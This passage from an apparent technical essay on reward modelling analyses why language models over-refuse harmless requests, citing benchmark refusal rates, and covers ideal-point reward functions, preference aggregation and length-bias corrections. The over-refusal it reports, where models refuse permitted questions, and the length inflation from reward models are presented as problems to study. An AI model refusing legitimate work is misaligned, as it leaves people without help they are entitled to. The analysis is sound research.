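| Answers judged safe | 87% | 90% |
| Judged the more helpful of the pair | 30% | 53% |

The remaining pairs were ties. GPT-5 had a similar lead over o3. Its answers were judged safe 90 per cent of the time, against 85 per cent for o3, and 56 per cent of helpfulness judgements favoured GPT-5, while 32 per cent favoured o3. But those two models differ in many ways besides safety training.

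These results are encouraging about how models refuse, but they provide less evidence about over-refusal. In a separate test on about 9,000 prompts from ChatGPT users, an automated grader scored the helpfulness of safe answers from 1 to 4. The average rose by more than a point on malicious prompts but only slightly on harmless and ambiguous ones, where over-refusal would occur. The scale gave a bare refusal 1 and a refusal with useful alternatives up to 3, so a model could gain two points by declining more constructively.

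The experiments also don't show that multiplying the scores works better than adding them with a sensible weight. The comparison model learned when to refuse instead of learning to maximise a sum of the same two scores, and its example answers were different too.

### When a model misjudges the request

Over-refusal may instead occur because the model misclassifies the Python question as a violent one, even though the reward gives enough weight to helpfulness.

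A short calculation shows how the two explanations fit together. Leave partial help aside, and let p be the model's estimate of the chance that a request is harmful. With the scores in the table, full help has an expected reward of 1 + 0.9w(1 − p), and a refusal earns 0.2 + w. Refusing is better when

p > (0.8 − 0.1w) / 0.9w.

This threshold is 33 per cent if the weight on safety is 2, and 7 per cent if the weight is 5. A model that assigns a 20 per cent chance of harm to the Python question would therefore answer it at a weight of 2 but refuse it at a weight of 5. A model that correctly recognised the question as harmless would answer it at either weight. At weights above 8, refusing would be better even if the chance of harm was zero, so recognising the question as harmless wouldn't prevent a refusal.

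How well a model recognises harmless requests affects how often it over-refuses. XSTest, a widely used test of over-refusal, pairs harmless questions with harmful ones that use similar words. *The Refusal–Compliance Tradeoff* (2026) found that several models refused more harmless questions on XSTest than on OR-Bench, which uses requests of unclear intent, and concluded that surface wording can trigger refusals. The effect can be small. Llama-3-8B refused 4.2 per cent of the harmless XSTest questions, and Qwen-2.5-7B refused 0.4 per cent.

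Mu and colleagues obtained better evidence by changing only the size of the grader that computes the rule-based reward. The largest grader judged the properties of answers correctly about 94 per cent of the time, and the smallest about 44 per cent. Larger graders led to fewer needless refusals, while safety stayed about the same. The rules were identical, so the improvement came from applying them more accurately.

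The weight on safety also matters less when a reward model is good at telling harmful requests from reasonable ones. When Bai and colleagues trained reward models with ten times the weight on harmlessness comparisons, accuracy on helpfulness fell by 7.4 per cent in their smallest model but by only 1.5 per cent in their largest, which was about 4,000 times bigger. They suggest that larger models are better at making this distinction.

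But in *SSP-Bench* (2026), models that refused more harmful requests also tended to refuse more harmless ones (a rank correlation of 0.84, where 1 would mean an identical order). The Qwen 3.5 models scored 98 to 99 per cent on safety but complied with only 78 to 84 per cent of the harmless prompts. The correlation is what one would expect if developers had mainly set different thresholds for refusing. If models differed only in how well they recognised harmful requests, those that refused more of them should also have refused fewer harmless ones.

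The same trade-off can appear between versions of a model. Anthropic reports that in coding tasks related to cybersecurity, Claude Sonnet 5 refuses malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also over-refuses more.

Thresholds don't explain all the over-refusal in *SSP-Bench* either. On average, models refused 16.3 per cent of harmless prompts about hate and discrimination, but only 3.3 per cent of those about illegal activities. They may be worse at recognising harmless questions about discrimination, or their developers may have trained them to be more careful with the subject.

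### Why correct labels can still teach refusals

Over-refusal can arise without a reward model. *Revisiting Over-refusal in Safety-aligned Large Language Models* (Chen, Hao and colleagues, 2026) studied models trained to imitate example answers. The data paired harmful prompts with refusals and harmless look-alikes with helpful answers, so every label was correct. The models still refused some look-alikes.

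Training a model on one example also affects how it answers other prompts. Each example has a gradient, the direction in which to change the model's weights to make that example's answer more or less likely. Refusals resemble one another, so the gradients from harmful examples point in nearly the same direction and add up. Helpful answers differ from prompt to prompt, so their gradients are more scattered. Learning to refuse a harmful prompt also makes the model more likely to refuse harmless prompts that resemble it.

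Chen and colleagues measure this with a margin for each look-alike prompt:

m = log P(refusal) − log P(correct helpful answer).

Suppose one step of training on harmful examples raises the first term by 0.03 and the second by 0.01, so the margin grows by 0.02. After a hundred such steps, the margin has grown by 2, which multiplies the odds of refusing by 7.4. If refusing and helping were the only options, a 10 per cent chance of refusal would rise to 45 per cent, unless training on the look-alikes pushed it back down.

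The models seemed to distinguish the two kinds of prompt internally. In a 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 model, the internal activity for harmful prompts and for harmless prompts that resemble them was visibly distinct in a middle layer, but overlapped increasingly in later layers. The model may therefore contain information that could have prevented a refusal without that information affecting its answer. Such a fault falls between poor recognition and a badly shaped reward.

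To correct it, the researchers removed from the look-alikes' gradients any component that lay along the main directions of refusal. They also trained the model to keep the two kinds of prompt further apart internally. These are the shares of prompts answered in OR-Bench-Hard, a set of especially difficult harmless requests:

| Model | Before | Ordinary training on the examples | With the correction |
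|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2, 7 billion parameters | 26.5% | 66.0% | 77.0% |
| Llama 2, 13 billion parameters | 20.0% | 59.0% | 73.0% |
| Gemma, 7 billion parameters | 62.3% | 58.1% | 70.1% |

In the Llama models, most of the improvement came from including correctly labelled look-alikes. Ordinary training slightly increased Gemma's refusals on this test but reduced them on XSTest. Scores on tests with harmful requests stayed high throughout. These models are small and old by 2026 standards, and the experiments don't show how much the same effect contributes to refusals in a large model trained with reinforcement learning.

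### Separate rewards for reasoning and answering

A model that reasons before it answers can work out what an ambiguous request means. Kim and Kumar (2026), in *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, argue that after safety training, the reasoning often only justifies an answer the model would have given anyway. They trained a model with 1.5 billion parameters to explore the harmful reading of a request and then return to a safe answer.

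On harmful prompts, the model earned one reward for harmful content in its reasoning and another for safety in its final answer. The first reward was capped at 0.3 so that the model gained nothing by making its reasoning even more harmful. On harmless prompts, the model earned a reward for being helpful. When the researchers applied the combined reward to the whole output, the reasoning became steadily more harmful, even on harmless prompts, and answers to those prompts became less helpful. Training worked once they applied each reward only to its own part of the output.

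They combined the share of attacks the model resisted and the share of harmless requests it answered into one score, the quadratic mean (the square root of the average of the two squared shares). The new model scored 0.930 out of 1, compared with 0.892 for a model rewarded only for the safety of its final answer on harmful prompts. For the same average, the quadratic mean is slightly higher when the two shares are uneven. A model that resisted every attack and answered 70 per cent of harmless requests would score 0.863, while one with 85 per cent on both would score 0.850. The combined score alone doesn't show how much of the gain came from fewer refusals of harmless requests.

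The experiment suggests that a reward can improve recognition, so the two explanations of over-refusal are not fully separate. But to use such a reward, a developer would have to train a model to write out harmful plans and rely on it to stop before answering.

### How often current models over-refuse

Over-refusal has almost disappeared on the older tests. *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that recent models refused only 0.4 to 2.8 per cent of XSTest prompts, where an answer counted as a refusal if two automated judges agreed. But the models refused 15.2 to 45.2 per cent of the prompts in FalseReject, a newer and harder set of harmless requests.

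Refusal rates can be much higher in particular subjects. *RefusalBench* (2026) tested models on biology research requests. On 12 harmless prompts, each tried five times, Claude Opus 4.7 refused 91.7 per cent of the time and Claude Sonnet 4.6 refused 41.7 per cent. Across all the test's prompts, including riskier ones, DeepSeek R1 refused none and Mistral Large 3 refused 0.6 per cent. A low refusal rate can therefore mean that a model helps with everything, not that it tells harmless requests from risky ones. Refusals can also depend heavily on how the prompts are framed. Amazon Nova Pro refused 0.6 per cent of prompts in the standard version of the test and 86.7 per cent in one alternative framing.

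Some refusals come from classifiers, which developers run separately from the language model to block requests or answers flagged as dangerous. Anthropic reports that its Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models very rarely over-refuse prompts about its usage policy, users' wellbeing and bias. For the later Fable 5.1, Anthropic gave the cybersecurity classifiers a wide safety margin and accepted that they would block some harmless uses.

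A benchmark that reports a single refusal rate counts a classifier's blocks together with the model's own refusals. On OR-Bench-Hard, a classifier blocked 17.4 per cent of the harmless prompts sent to Claude Opus 5, and the model refused a further 6.2 per cent. Nearly three-quarters of the apparent over-refusal came from the classifier, and changing the language model's reward would not remove those blocks.

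## Which reward functions can represent a peak?

A straight-line reward needs only one more term to have a peak: the square of the attribute. Let x be an answer's level of detail, from 0 to 10. Let a be the level a person likes best, and let k set how quickly liking falls on either side of it. The hill-shaped reward is then

r(x) = −k(x − a)² = 2kax − kx² − ka².

Under the Bradley-Terry model, the difference between two scores equals the log-odds that one answer beats the other, meaning the logarithm of its chance of winning divided by its chance of losing. The constant ka² cancels, which leaves

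log-odds that i beats j = b₁(xᵢ − xⱼ) + b₂(xᵢ² − xⱼ²), with b₁ = 2ka and b₂ = −k.

Ordinary logistic regression, the standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, can estimate b₁ and b₂ from people's choices. The ideal point is then

a = −b₁ / (2b₂).

The developer doesn't need to guess the best level in advance, because the regression estimates it. If b₁ = 1.2 and b₂ = −0.1, the ideal point is 1.2 / 0.2 = 6, and k is 0.1. Level 4 is two units from the ideal and level 9 is three, so level 4 should beat level 9 with log-odds of 1.2 × (−5) − 0.1 × (−65) = 0.5, or 62 per cent of the time.

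Nasipuri, Chowdhury and Roy (2026) give an example in *Axiom Satisfiability of Linear Rewards in Alignment* that shows what the extra term adds. Three answers lie at 0, 1 and 2 on a line. A linear reward can produce only two of their six possible rankings, and neither puts the middle answer first. With a squared term, all six are possible. Requiring its coefficient b₂ to be negative removes the two rankings that put the middle answer last, which are also the two that Coombs's theory rules out. Nasipuri and colleagues instead obtain the missing rankings by adding a separate correction to each answer's score. They note that these corrections can't be used for new answers, which a reward model has to score.

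### Where the comparisons have to fall

Factoring the formula shows which comparisons are informative:

log-odds that i beats j = 2k(xᵢ − xⱼ)(a − m),

where m is the midpoint between the two levels. The more detailed answer tends to win if the midpoint is below the ideal point and to lose if it is above. A choice between levels 3 and 5 is therefore evidence about whether the ideal is above or below 4. If every midpoint is below the ideal, the more detailed answer usually wins every kind of comparison. The only sign of a peak is that it wins less often as the midpoint rises, and the regression has to extrapolate from that trend.

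The table gives the approximate standard error of the estimated ideal point when k is 0.1, the true ideal is 6 and people make 400 comparisons, half of each kind.

| Levels compared | Standard error of the ideal point |
|---|---|
| 2 with 4, and 8 with 10 | 0.3 |
| 1 with 3, and 3 with 5 | 0.9 |
| 2 with 3, and 3 with 4 | 3.2 |

With the narrowest range, the data barely show a peak. In about one in six such datasets, the estimate of b₂ would be positive, and the formula for a would then give the curve's minimum instead of its peak.

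Some pairs of answers need midpoints below the peak, and others need midpoints above it. Including answers from both sides of the peak is not enough if every pair has the same midpoint. For example, people whose ideal level of detail is 6 would split evenly between levels 2 and 10 and between levels 4 and 8, but so would people who didn't care about detail.

The quadratic also assumes that liking falls equally fast on both sides of the peak. For length, a developer can relax this assumption by using the logarithm of the word count as x, which makes 100 and 400 words equally far from an ideal of 200. The quadratic can still produce a false peak when liking only levels off.

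The best level can also depend on the prompt. Let z be 1 if the user asks for a tutorial and 0 if the user asks a quick question, and add the term b₃z(xᵢ − xⱼ) to the log-odds. The ideal point becomes

a = −(b₁ + b₃z) / (2b₂).

With b₃ = 0.8, it is 6 for a quick question and 10 for a tutorial. The same term could make the best level of agreement high when the user is right and low when the user is wrong, if someone has recorded whether the user is right.

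### PAL: ideal points in a learned space

The regression works only for attributes that someone has named and measured. PAL, the ideal-point reward model introduced earlier, avoids this limit by learning its own scales. A neural network turns each prompt and answer into a list of numbers that defines a point in a space, and the score depends on how close that point is to the user's ideal point. Chen and colleagues call this design PAL-A in a later version of the paper.

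PAL-A learns a few shared points, called prototypes, and represents each user's ideal point as a weighted average of them. On a single scale with prototypes at 2 and 8, weights of one-third and two-thirds give an ideal point of 6. The weights can't be negative and must add up to 1, so for a user whose true ideal is 10, the estimate would be 8 at most. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL will not work for new users who fall outside the range of the prototypes.

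When the network is a simple linear map, the difference between the scores of answers l and r is

xₗᵀMxₗ − xᵣᵀMxᵣ + (xₗ − xᵣ)ᵀQw,

where xₗ and xᵣ are now lists of numbers. This is the earlier regression in many dimensions. The matrix M holds the coefficients of the squared terms, and Qw holds those of the linear terms. Everyone shares M and Q, and only the weights w belong to the individual. PAL-A therefore lets people differ in where their liking peaks but assumes that it falls off in the same way for everyone.

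Sharing the curvature across people greatly reduces the data needed from each. Suppose one person makes only 20 comparisons, half between levels 1 and 3 and half between 3 and 5. If the regression has to estimate both k and a from these choices, the standard error of the ideal point is about 4. If k is already known from other people's choices, the standard error is about 1.3, because how often the person picks the more detailed answer then shows how far away the ideal is. Chen and colleagues prove a similar general result, that with enough users, the number of comparisons each must make grows with the number of prototypes, which can be as low as two, and not with the number of dimensions in the representation.

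A second design, PAL-B, makes the ideal point depend on the prompt. It represents answers and prototypes as arrows of length 1 and scores an answer by its dot product with the user's combination of prototypes, which is largest when the two point the same way. For two arrows u and v of length 1,

‖u − v‖² = 2 − 2u·v,

so a larger dot product means a smaller distance and the reward still has a peak. This depends on the fixed length. *SynthesizeMe! Inducing Persona-Guided Prompts for Personalized Reward Models in LLMs* (2025) describes its version of PAL as a dot product between the answer's representation and the user's ideal point. If the answer's representation can have any length, such a reward is linear, and a longer arrow in the right direction always scores higher.

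### What the tests of PAL show

Chen and colleagues tested PAL on pairs of summaries of Reddit posts. The table gives the share of choices that each method predicted correctly, for users in the training data and for new users. PAL learned each new user's weights from ten comparisons.

| Method | Known users | New users |
|---|---|---|
| One preference for everyone | 58.9% | 55.4% |
| Earlier personalised method | 91.1% | 54.6% |
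| PAL-A | 90.0% | 73.4% |
| PAL-B | 92.8% | 91.6% |

These results show that PAL can quickly identify a new user's group, but not that it can learn a peak. The labels in this version of the dataset depend on summary length, with one group always preferring the longer summary and the other the shorter one, so a reward that rises or falls linearly with length would describe any user's preferences perfectly.

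The advantage of several ideal points nearly disappeared when PAL predicted the labellers' real choices. In the first version of the work, Chen and colleagues report an accuracy of 59.3 per cent with one prototype, 59.7 per cent with five and 59.5 per cent with ten. They attribute this to the way researchers collect such data. Labellers follow a strict rubric, and researchers may keep only labellers who agree with them, which removes the differences PAL is meant to learn. In one large dataset of image preferences, people who judged the same pair disagreed only about 6 per cent of the time.

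PAL recovered peaks in a simulation. Chen and colleagues created three groups of artificial users, each of whom preferred whichever item was nearer to their group's ideal point. Accuracy was 72.2 per cent with one prototype, 84.0 per cent with two and 91.3 per cent with three. The single prototype ended up near the centre of the three groups' ideal points. The artificial users followed PAL's assumptions exactly, so the simulation shows that the method can find such peaks but does not show that people have them.

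A peak in PAL's learned space also need not be a peak in any attribute that people would recognise. Suppose the network maps an answer's level of detail, x, to (x − 5)², and the user's ideal point is at 16. Levels 1 and 9 both map to that point, so the reward has two peaks in detail and a dip between them. Suppose instead that the network maps x to x/10 and the ideal point is at 2. No answer up to level 10 reaches that point, so the reward rises with detail across that whole range. Only scoring real answers at several levels of detail would show which case applies.

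### Methods that came after PAL

Most later methods that were compared with PAL have dropped the ideal point. Several give each user a weighted combination of shared reward functions, according to *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization* (2026). This combination can still have a peak that differs between users. If one shared function is x and another is −x², weights of 1.2 and 0.1 give the curve that peaks at 6. Both weights can vary, so people can differ in where their liking peaks and how sharply it falls. Whether the shared functions include such a curve depends on the training data.

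These methods have predicted choices much better than PAL in their developers' own comparisons. The method in *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization* (2025) outperformed another method, VPL, when it had 10 or 20 responses from each user. In the same comparison, VPL scored 78 to 80 per cent and PAL scored 56 to 61 per cent. *PerSPL* (2026) reports results for 38 active users of Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote on pairs of answers. PAL's accuracy was 58.4 per cent, compared with 79.8 per cent for a method that mixes shared reward functions and 82.0 per cent for PerSPL. The gap is approximate because PAL's figure pools all the comparisons, while the other two are averages over users.

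PAL's poor results show that building a peak into a reward model doesn't guarantee accurate predictions. Because the methods differ in much besides the shape of the reward, the results don't establish that people lack ideal points. None of these comparisons measured whether a method found the right level of a particular attribute.

Some personalised methods cannot represent a peak in the attributes they score. *Robust Preference Alignment via Directional Neighborhood Consensus* (2025) scores answers for helpfulness and verbosity and represents a user as a direction, such as 0.8 for helpfulness and 0.6 for verbosity. Because these weights are fixed, the reward for this user is always higher for the more verbose of two equally helpful answers.

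### Other ways to draw the curve

Statisticians have developed many other functions that can rise and fall. They differ most at levels that nobody has compared, where a reward model's errors do the most damage.

| Reward function | What it assumes | Data it needs | Beyond the data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quadratic | One symmetrical peak | Pairs with midpoints on both sides of the peak | Falls faster and faster |
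| Additive splines | Each attribute has its own smooth curve | Comparisons across the whole range of every attribute | Continues the last piece of the curve |
| Curve limited to one peak | Liking changes direction at most once | Less than a free curve, but still both sides of the peak | Can't rise again once it has fallen |
| Gaussian process | Similar levels have similar scores | Often a few hundred well-chosen comparisons | Returns to its starting average and becomes very uncertain |
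| Psychometric ideal-point model | People and answers lie on one scale | Many people judging the same answers | Usually flattens out |
| Unconstrained network | Very little | Many varied comparisons | Depends on the network and its training |

A spline is a curve made of short polynomial pieces that join smoothly. An additive reward gives each attribute its own spline and adds up the results:

r = s₁(detail) + s₂(confidence) + s₃(warmth).

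A developer can plot each curve in an additive reward and see whether it falls or only levels off. But an additive reward can't represent an attribute whose effect depends on another attribute. In Sun and Wang's experiment, adapting to the user's opinion made a neutral chatbot seem more authentic and a complimentary one less so. In an additive reward, adapting would have to change the score by the same amount in both cases. Representing the result requires a joint surface for praise and agreement, which takes more data to fit than two separate curves.

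Beyond the highest level in the training comparisons, a spline's predictions depend on its final piece. A natural spline, which is a common type, continues in a straight line. In the earlier example, where the true value is 10x − x² and the training answers only go up to 4, its predicted reward would keep rising by about 2 points per level, even past the true peak at 5.

Limiting the curve to a single peak prevents a few odd votes from creating extra bumps. One way is to write

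r(x) = w₀x − w₁max(0, x − t₁) − w₂max(0, x − t₂) − …,

where t₁, t₂ and so on are fixed levels and w₁, w₂ and so on can't be negative. Each term can make the curve less steep, or turn it downwards, but never turn it back up. With w₀ = 1, w₁ = 2 and t₁ = 5, the reward rises by one point per level up to 5 and then falls by one point per level.

This doesn't force the reward to fall within the available range. *Bandits with Single-Peaked Preferences and Limited Resources* (2025), on systems that learn what users like by repeatedly choosing options for them, defines a single-peaked user as one whose values satisfy

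θ₁ ≤ … ≤ θₚ ≥ … ≥ θ_K,

where option p is the peak and K is the number of options. This definition also covers users who always want more and users whose liking levels off. The constraint is useful when the data contain a noisy decline, but it can't supply a decline that the data don't contain.

A Gaussian process starts with a distribution of possible curves and keeps those that fit people's choices, so it gives a best estimate and a measure of uncertainty at every level. Suppose the starting average is 0, the standard deviation is 1, and the correlation between the scores of two levels is exp(−d²/8), where d is the distance between them. If level 4 is then found to have a score of exactly 1, the best estimate is 0.61 for level 6, 0.14 for level 8 and 0.01 for level 10.

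The apparent peak at level 4 appears because the process returns to its starting average after that level, not because anyone has rejected a more detailed answer. The growing uncertainty shows this, as the standard deviation rises from 0 at level 4 to 0.8 at level 6 and almost 1 at level 10. A developer can use these figures to decide which answers people should compare next. The main drawback is computing time, which with the standard method grows about a thousandfold when the number of distinct answers grows tenfold.

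Psychologists who measure attitudes often ask people to judge one statement at a time. In an ideal-point response model, a person is most likely to agree with a statement that matches their own position, and less likely to agree the further the statement is from that position in either direction. A moderate and a radical might reject the same political statement for opposite reasons, the moderate because it is too radical and the radical because it is too mild. Some of these models represent the two kinds of rejection separately.

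Developers could borrow this by asking users whether an answer is too brief, about right or too long. A user who calls a level 8 answer too long shows that their ideal is below 8, whereas a low rating alone could mean that their ideal is above or below 8. Estimating the positions of answers and people together is harder because many people must judge the same answers. Most answers in reward-model datasets appear in just one comparison. Using an attribute measured from the text, such as length, avoids that problem.

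The chance of agreement in these models often follows a bell-shaped curve, which is almost flat far from the ideal. If a developer used that chance as the reward, a user whose ideal is 2 might get nearly the same reward for levels 8 and 10, and training would only weakly favor level 8. A quadratic reward with k = 0.1 separates those levels by 2.8 points.

An unconstrained network can learn any of these curves, along with interactions and differences between prompts, but its scores are hard to predict at levels that nobody has compared. For example, the score curve of a small network built from units of the form max(0, x) always ends in a straight line, which may slope upwards or downwards.

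A developer can combine the two approaches by scoring an answer's content with a network and one measured attribute, such as length, with a single-peaked curve. But the network also receives information about length and may learn to reward longer answers enough to cancel the curve. The developer therefore has to check the total reward, not only the curve.

### When people's peaks differ

Suppose there are two equal groups of users. One group's ideal level of warmth is −2 and the other's is 2, measured from the middle of the scale. Liking in each group follows a bell-shaped curve,

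u(x) = exp(−(x − c)² / (2s²)),

where c is the group's ideal and s is how broad its tastes are. The average liking of all users is the same on both sides of the middle:

| Distance from the middle | Narrow tastes (s = 1) | Medium tastes (s = 2) | Broad tastes (s = 3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.14 | 0.61 | 0.80 |
| 1 | 0.31 | 0.60 | 0.78 |
| 2 | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.71 |
| 4 | 0.07 | 0.31 | 0.47 |

With narrow tastes, the average has two peaks, and a compromise at the middle level pleases almost nobody. With medium tastes, each group clearly prefers one side, but the average is nearly flat between −1 and 1, so a researcher might conclude that small changes in warmth don't matter. With broad tastes, the average has a single peak at 0, which is nobody's ideal but suits everyone fairly well. Two equal bell curves merge into one peak when their centres are no more than 2s apart.

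Quadratic curves with the same k always average to a single peak:

average of −k(x − aᵢ)² = −k(x − ā)² − k × Var(a),

where ā is the mean of people's ideal points and Var(a) is their variance. The peak is at the mean however far apart the groups are. A developer who fits one quadratic to everyone's ratings would therefore find a moderate ideal point and no sign of disagreement. Fitting a curve for each user, or at least plotting a flexible one for everybody, would be more informative.

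### What a reward model learns from a divided public

Training on comparisons doesn't average people's values in this way. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, imagine three equally common types of reader who give summaries these values:

| Reader | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Likes long summaries | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Likes short summaries | 4 | 1 | 0 |
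| Slightly prefers medium | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 1.33 | 1 | 1.33 |

The medium summary has the lowest average value. But if each reader chooses according to the Bradley-Terry formula, it beats the short summary 50.3 per cent of the time, and the long one equally often. A reward model trained on these comparisons would score the medium summary highest, even though two-thirds of the readers have no peak at medium length and the rest hardly care.

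This happens because standard training ranks answers by their Borda count, which here means an answer's average chance of beating another answer from the dataset. A strong preference can't count for more than a certain win, so it loses much of its weight. *The Sign Estimator* likewise finds that the standard method gives weak preferences too much influence and strong ones too little. An and Du (2026) point out in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* that developers can end up using this voting rule without meaning to choose one.

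Shirali and colleagues regard the average value as the right target, partly because a person's choices reveal only differences between scores. Adding ten to all of one reader's scores changes none of that reader's choices, but it could change who counts as the worst-off reader, so a rule that protects the worst-off has no definite answer. Adding a constant to any reader's scores does not change how the average ranks the summaries.

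The case for the average still depends on treating one reader's 4 as worth four times another reader's 1. Someone who thinks each person should have an equal vote could defend the medium summary, since two of the three types prefer it to the short one and two prefer it to the long one. More data can't settle whether to use the average or a vote.

The Borda count also makes an answer's score depend on which other answers are in the dataset, which is harder to defend. In another example from Shirali and colleagues, raising the share of a third answer from 2 to 4 per cent reverses the order of the other two, even with unlimited data. A developer who added more very long answers to the comparisons might therefore move the reward's peak, although people's preferences had not changed.

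A more flexible reward does not solve the problem of disagreement either. Nasipuri and colleagues cite a proof by Hollender and Kraiczy that standard training can violate a majority preference, or even a unanimous one, when the reward is a polynomial of limited degree. A quadratic, which is one such polynomial, can represent a single person's peak, but fitting it to a group with mixed preferences may still give a ranking that the group would reject.

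### One level for everyone or one for each person?

If everyone receives the compromise level, the formula for averaging quadratics gives an average loss of k × Var(a), where a is a user's ideal level. For two equal groups with ideals at −2 and 2, the variance is 4, so with k = 0.1 the loss is 0.4 points. That is the most that using personal ideal points could gain, and it would require knowing each user's ideal exactly.

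Using an estimated ideal point with a standard error of e causes an average loss of k × e², so in this example personal levels are better than the compromise only if e is below 2. With 20 comparisons per person, the earlier calculation gave a standard error of about 1.3 when the curvature was known, so personalising would help. When the curvature was not known, the standard error was about 4, and personalising would make answers worse.

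A developer can also start each new user at the group average and move towards the personal estimate as evidence accumulates. The best share of the distance to move is Var(a) / (Var(a) + e²), or about 70 per cent when e is 1.3. For PAL, Chen and colleagues similarly suggest the average of existing users as a new user's starting ideal point.

Both the average value and personal ideal points require developers to keep track of who made which choice. Shirali and colleagues prove that nobody can recover the average value from anonymous comparisons. For example, an even split between short and long answers could mean that everyone is indifferent or that half the users strongly prefer each. They also show how to improve the standard method when each comparison comes with just one other by the same person.

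*Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) proposes a middle course that doesn't require knowing people's identities. The method trains a small set of reward functions so that the share of functions scoring an answer higher matches the share of people who prefer it. If 60 per cent of people choose the warmer of two answers, functions with 60 per cent of the total weight should score it higher. A few functions are enough for a good match. The developer can then train a separate language model on each function and let users choose among the models. For the groups at −2 and 2, this could give one reserved and one warm chatbot instead of a compromise that suits neither group. However, many different sets of functions fit the same votes, so the functions found in training may not correspond to real groups of people.

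*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests reward models on pairs of answers that are equally good in general but differ in how well they suit a particular user, and finds that this is still difficult for even the leading models.

Personal ideal points also suit some attributes better than others. Users are usually the best judges of how brief or reserved they want a chatbot to be, and the chatbot can comply without misleading anyone. But an ideal point for agreement would teach the chatbot which users like to be told they are right. Halpern and colleagues warn that extreme personalisation can reinforce people's biases and create echo chambers.

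## Can the training objective hold a model at the right level?

A developer whose reward model scores some attribute too generously can keep the model and change how training uses its score, instead of replacing it with an ideal-point reward. Length is a convenient test case for these remedies because a program can count words exactly and much of the research on correcting reward models concerns length bias.

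### Charging for every word

The simplest remedy, which Singhal and co-workers used in 2023, subtracts a fixed amount for each word:

corrected reward = r − λL,

where L is the answer's length and λ is the price per word. Such a penalty can't give a straight-line reward a peak, but it does create one if r rises more and more slowly. Suppose r = 6√L, with L in tens of words. The corrected reward is then highest at L = (3/λ)², which is 90 words if λ is 1, 360 words if λ is 0.5 and about 22 words if λ is 2. Small changes in the price move the peak a long way, and nothing in the formula reflects the length that readers want.

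Applying the same length penalty to all prompts can also shorten answers that weren't too long. *Where and What to Reward?* (2026) reports that training on a reward model lengthened only the answers to open-ended prompts. Answers to mathematics problems stayed between 433 and 557 tokens, close to the starting model's 466. Answers to open-ended prompts averaged 400 tokens when the training prompts were all mathematical and 729 when they were all chat.

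A penalty can also make very short answers attractive even when they are useless. Li, Lou and colleagues (2026), in *Tackling Length Inflation Without Trade-offs*, found that subtracting a length penalty made answers rapidly shorter and much worse at every strength they tried. They multiply the reward by a length factor instead:

r / (1 + αL/L̄),

where L̄ is the average length of a group of answers to the same prompt and α sets the strength. Suppose a good answer of average length has a quality score of 0.9, and a useless answer a tenth as long has a score of 0.1. Subtracting L/L̄ gives −0.1 for the good answer and 0 for the useless one, so the useless answer wins. Multiplying, with α = 1, gives 0.45 and 0.09. As with the product of helpfulness and safety, a good score on one factor can't make up for a very poor score on the other.

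On a set of competition mathematics problems, a model trained with this method solved 44.0 per cent using 8,760 tokens per answer, while one trained the ordinary way solved 41.0 per cent using 12,885. But the method always favours the shorter of two equally good answers. This suits mathematical reasoning, where extra words mainly waste computing time, better than it suits explanations, which can be too brief for their readers.

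Since length affects the reward before training compares the answers in a group, a good long answer can still score lower than a slightly worse short one. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) proposes that quality alone should decide whether training makes an answer more or less likely, with length affecting only the size of the change. This protects good long answers, but if the quality score favours length, training will still favour longer answers.

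### Taking length out of the score

Other methods try to remove the effect of length from the reward model's score before reinforcement learning. In *Loose lips sink ships*, Shen, Zheng and colleagues (2023) trained two reward models together so that their combined score would predict people's choices. The main model had 7 billion parameters. The smaller one had 560 million and received text with random noise added, so that it would learn little except length. The small model could then account for the effect of length, which left the main model to learn the rest. After training, the researchers discarded the small model and used the main model's score for reinforcement learning.

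ODIN, a 2024 method, gives a reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality, and uses only the quality output in training. It measures dependence on length with ordinary correlation, which detects straight-line relationships but can miss curved ones.

Zhao, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Bias Fitting to Mitigate Length Bias of Reward Model in RLHF*, developed FiMi-RM to capture the curve. It has three stages:

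1. The researchers train an ordinary reward model on people's comparisons and leave its length bias in place.
2. They train a small network to predict the reward model's scores from length alone. The network never sees the text, so it can learn only how the average score varies with length.
3. They train the reward model again to predict people's choices while reducing the correlation between its scores and the small network's predictions. The two models take turns, eight steps at a time, so that the small network can find any dependence on length that remains.

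The researchers tested the result on pairs in which people had preferred the longer answer and pairs in which they had preferred the shorter one. These are the shares of pairs that reward models built on Qwen2.5-7B ranked correctly:

| Reward model | Longer answer preferred | Shorter answer preferred | All pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 80.7% | 56.9% | 70.1% |
| Fixed length penalty | 79.8% | 59.0% | 70.5% |
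| ODIN | 78.6% | 59.5% | 70.1% |
| FiMi-RM | 73.6% | 65.7% | 69.8% |

FiMi-RM treated the two kinds of pair more equally, with almost no loss of overall accuracy. With best-of-8, the answers it chose averaged 125 tokens, compared with 148 for the ordinary reward model, and GPT-4 preferred them to the starting model's answers 76.4 per cent of the time, up from 73.8 per cent. Zhao and colleagues also used each reward model to label pairs for direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a language model on preferred and rejected answers without a separate reinforcement learning stage. FiMi-RM's labels cut the average answer from 254 to 174 tokens and raised the win rate from 61.7 to 67.3 per cent. They did not test FiMi-RM with reinforcement learning, which puts more optimisation pressure on a reward.

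The small network's curve rose steeply and almost linearly up to about 100 tokens. Beyond that it was much flatter and sometimes fell slightly. A fixed penalty per word therefore corrects too little for short answers, too much for long ones, or both.

The slight fall in the curve is weak evidence that people like answers less once they pass a certain length. The curve shows a reward model's average scores for different answers to different prompts, and the longest answers may have been worse for other reasons. The flattening could mean that people stop caring about length, or that the data included too few long answers for the reward model to learn what people think of them.

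### Indifference is an assumption too

FiMi-RM treats the whole curve as an error, so if its third stage succeeded completely, the average score would be the same at every length. This assumes that people are indifferent to length, rather than that they prefer more or a middling amount. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that people often prefer more detailed answers, and that whether their preferences are independent of length is still an open question.

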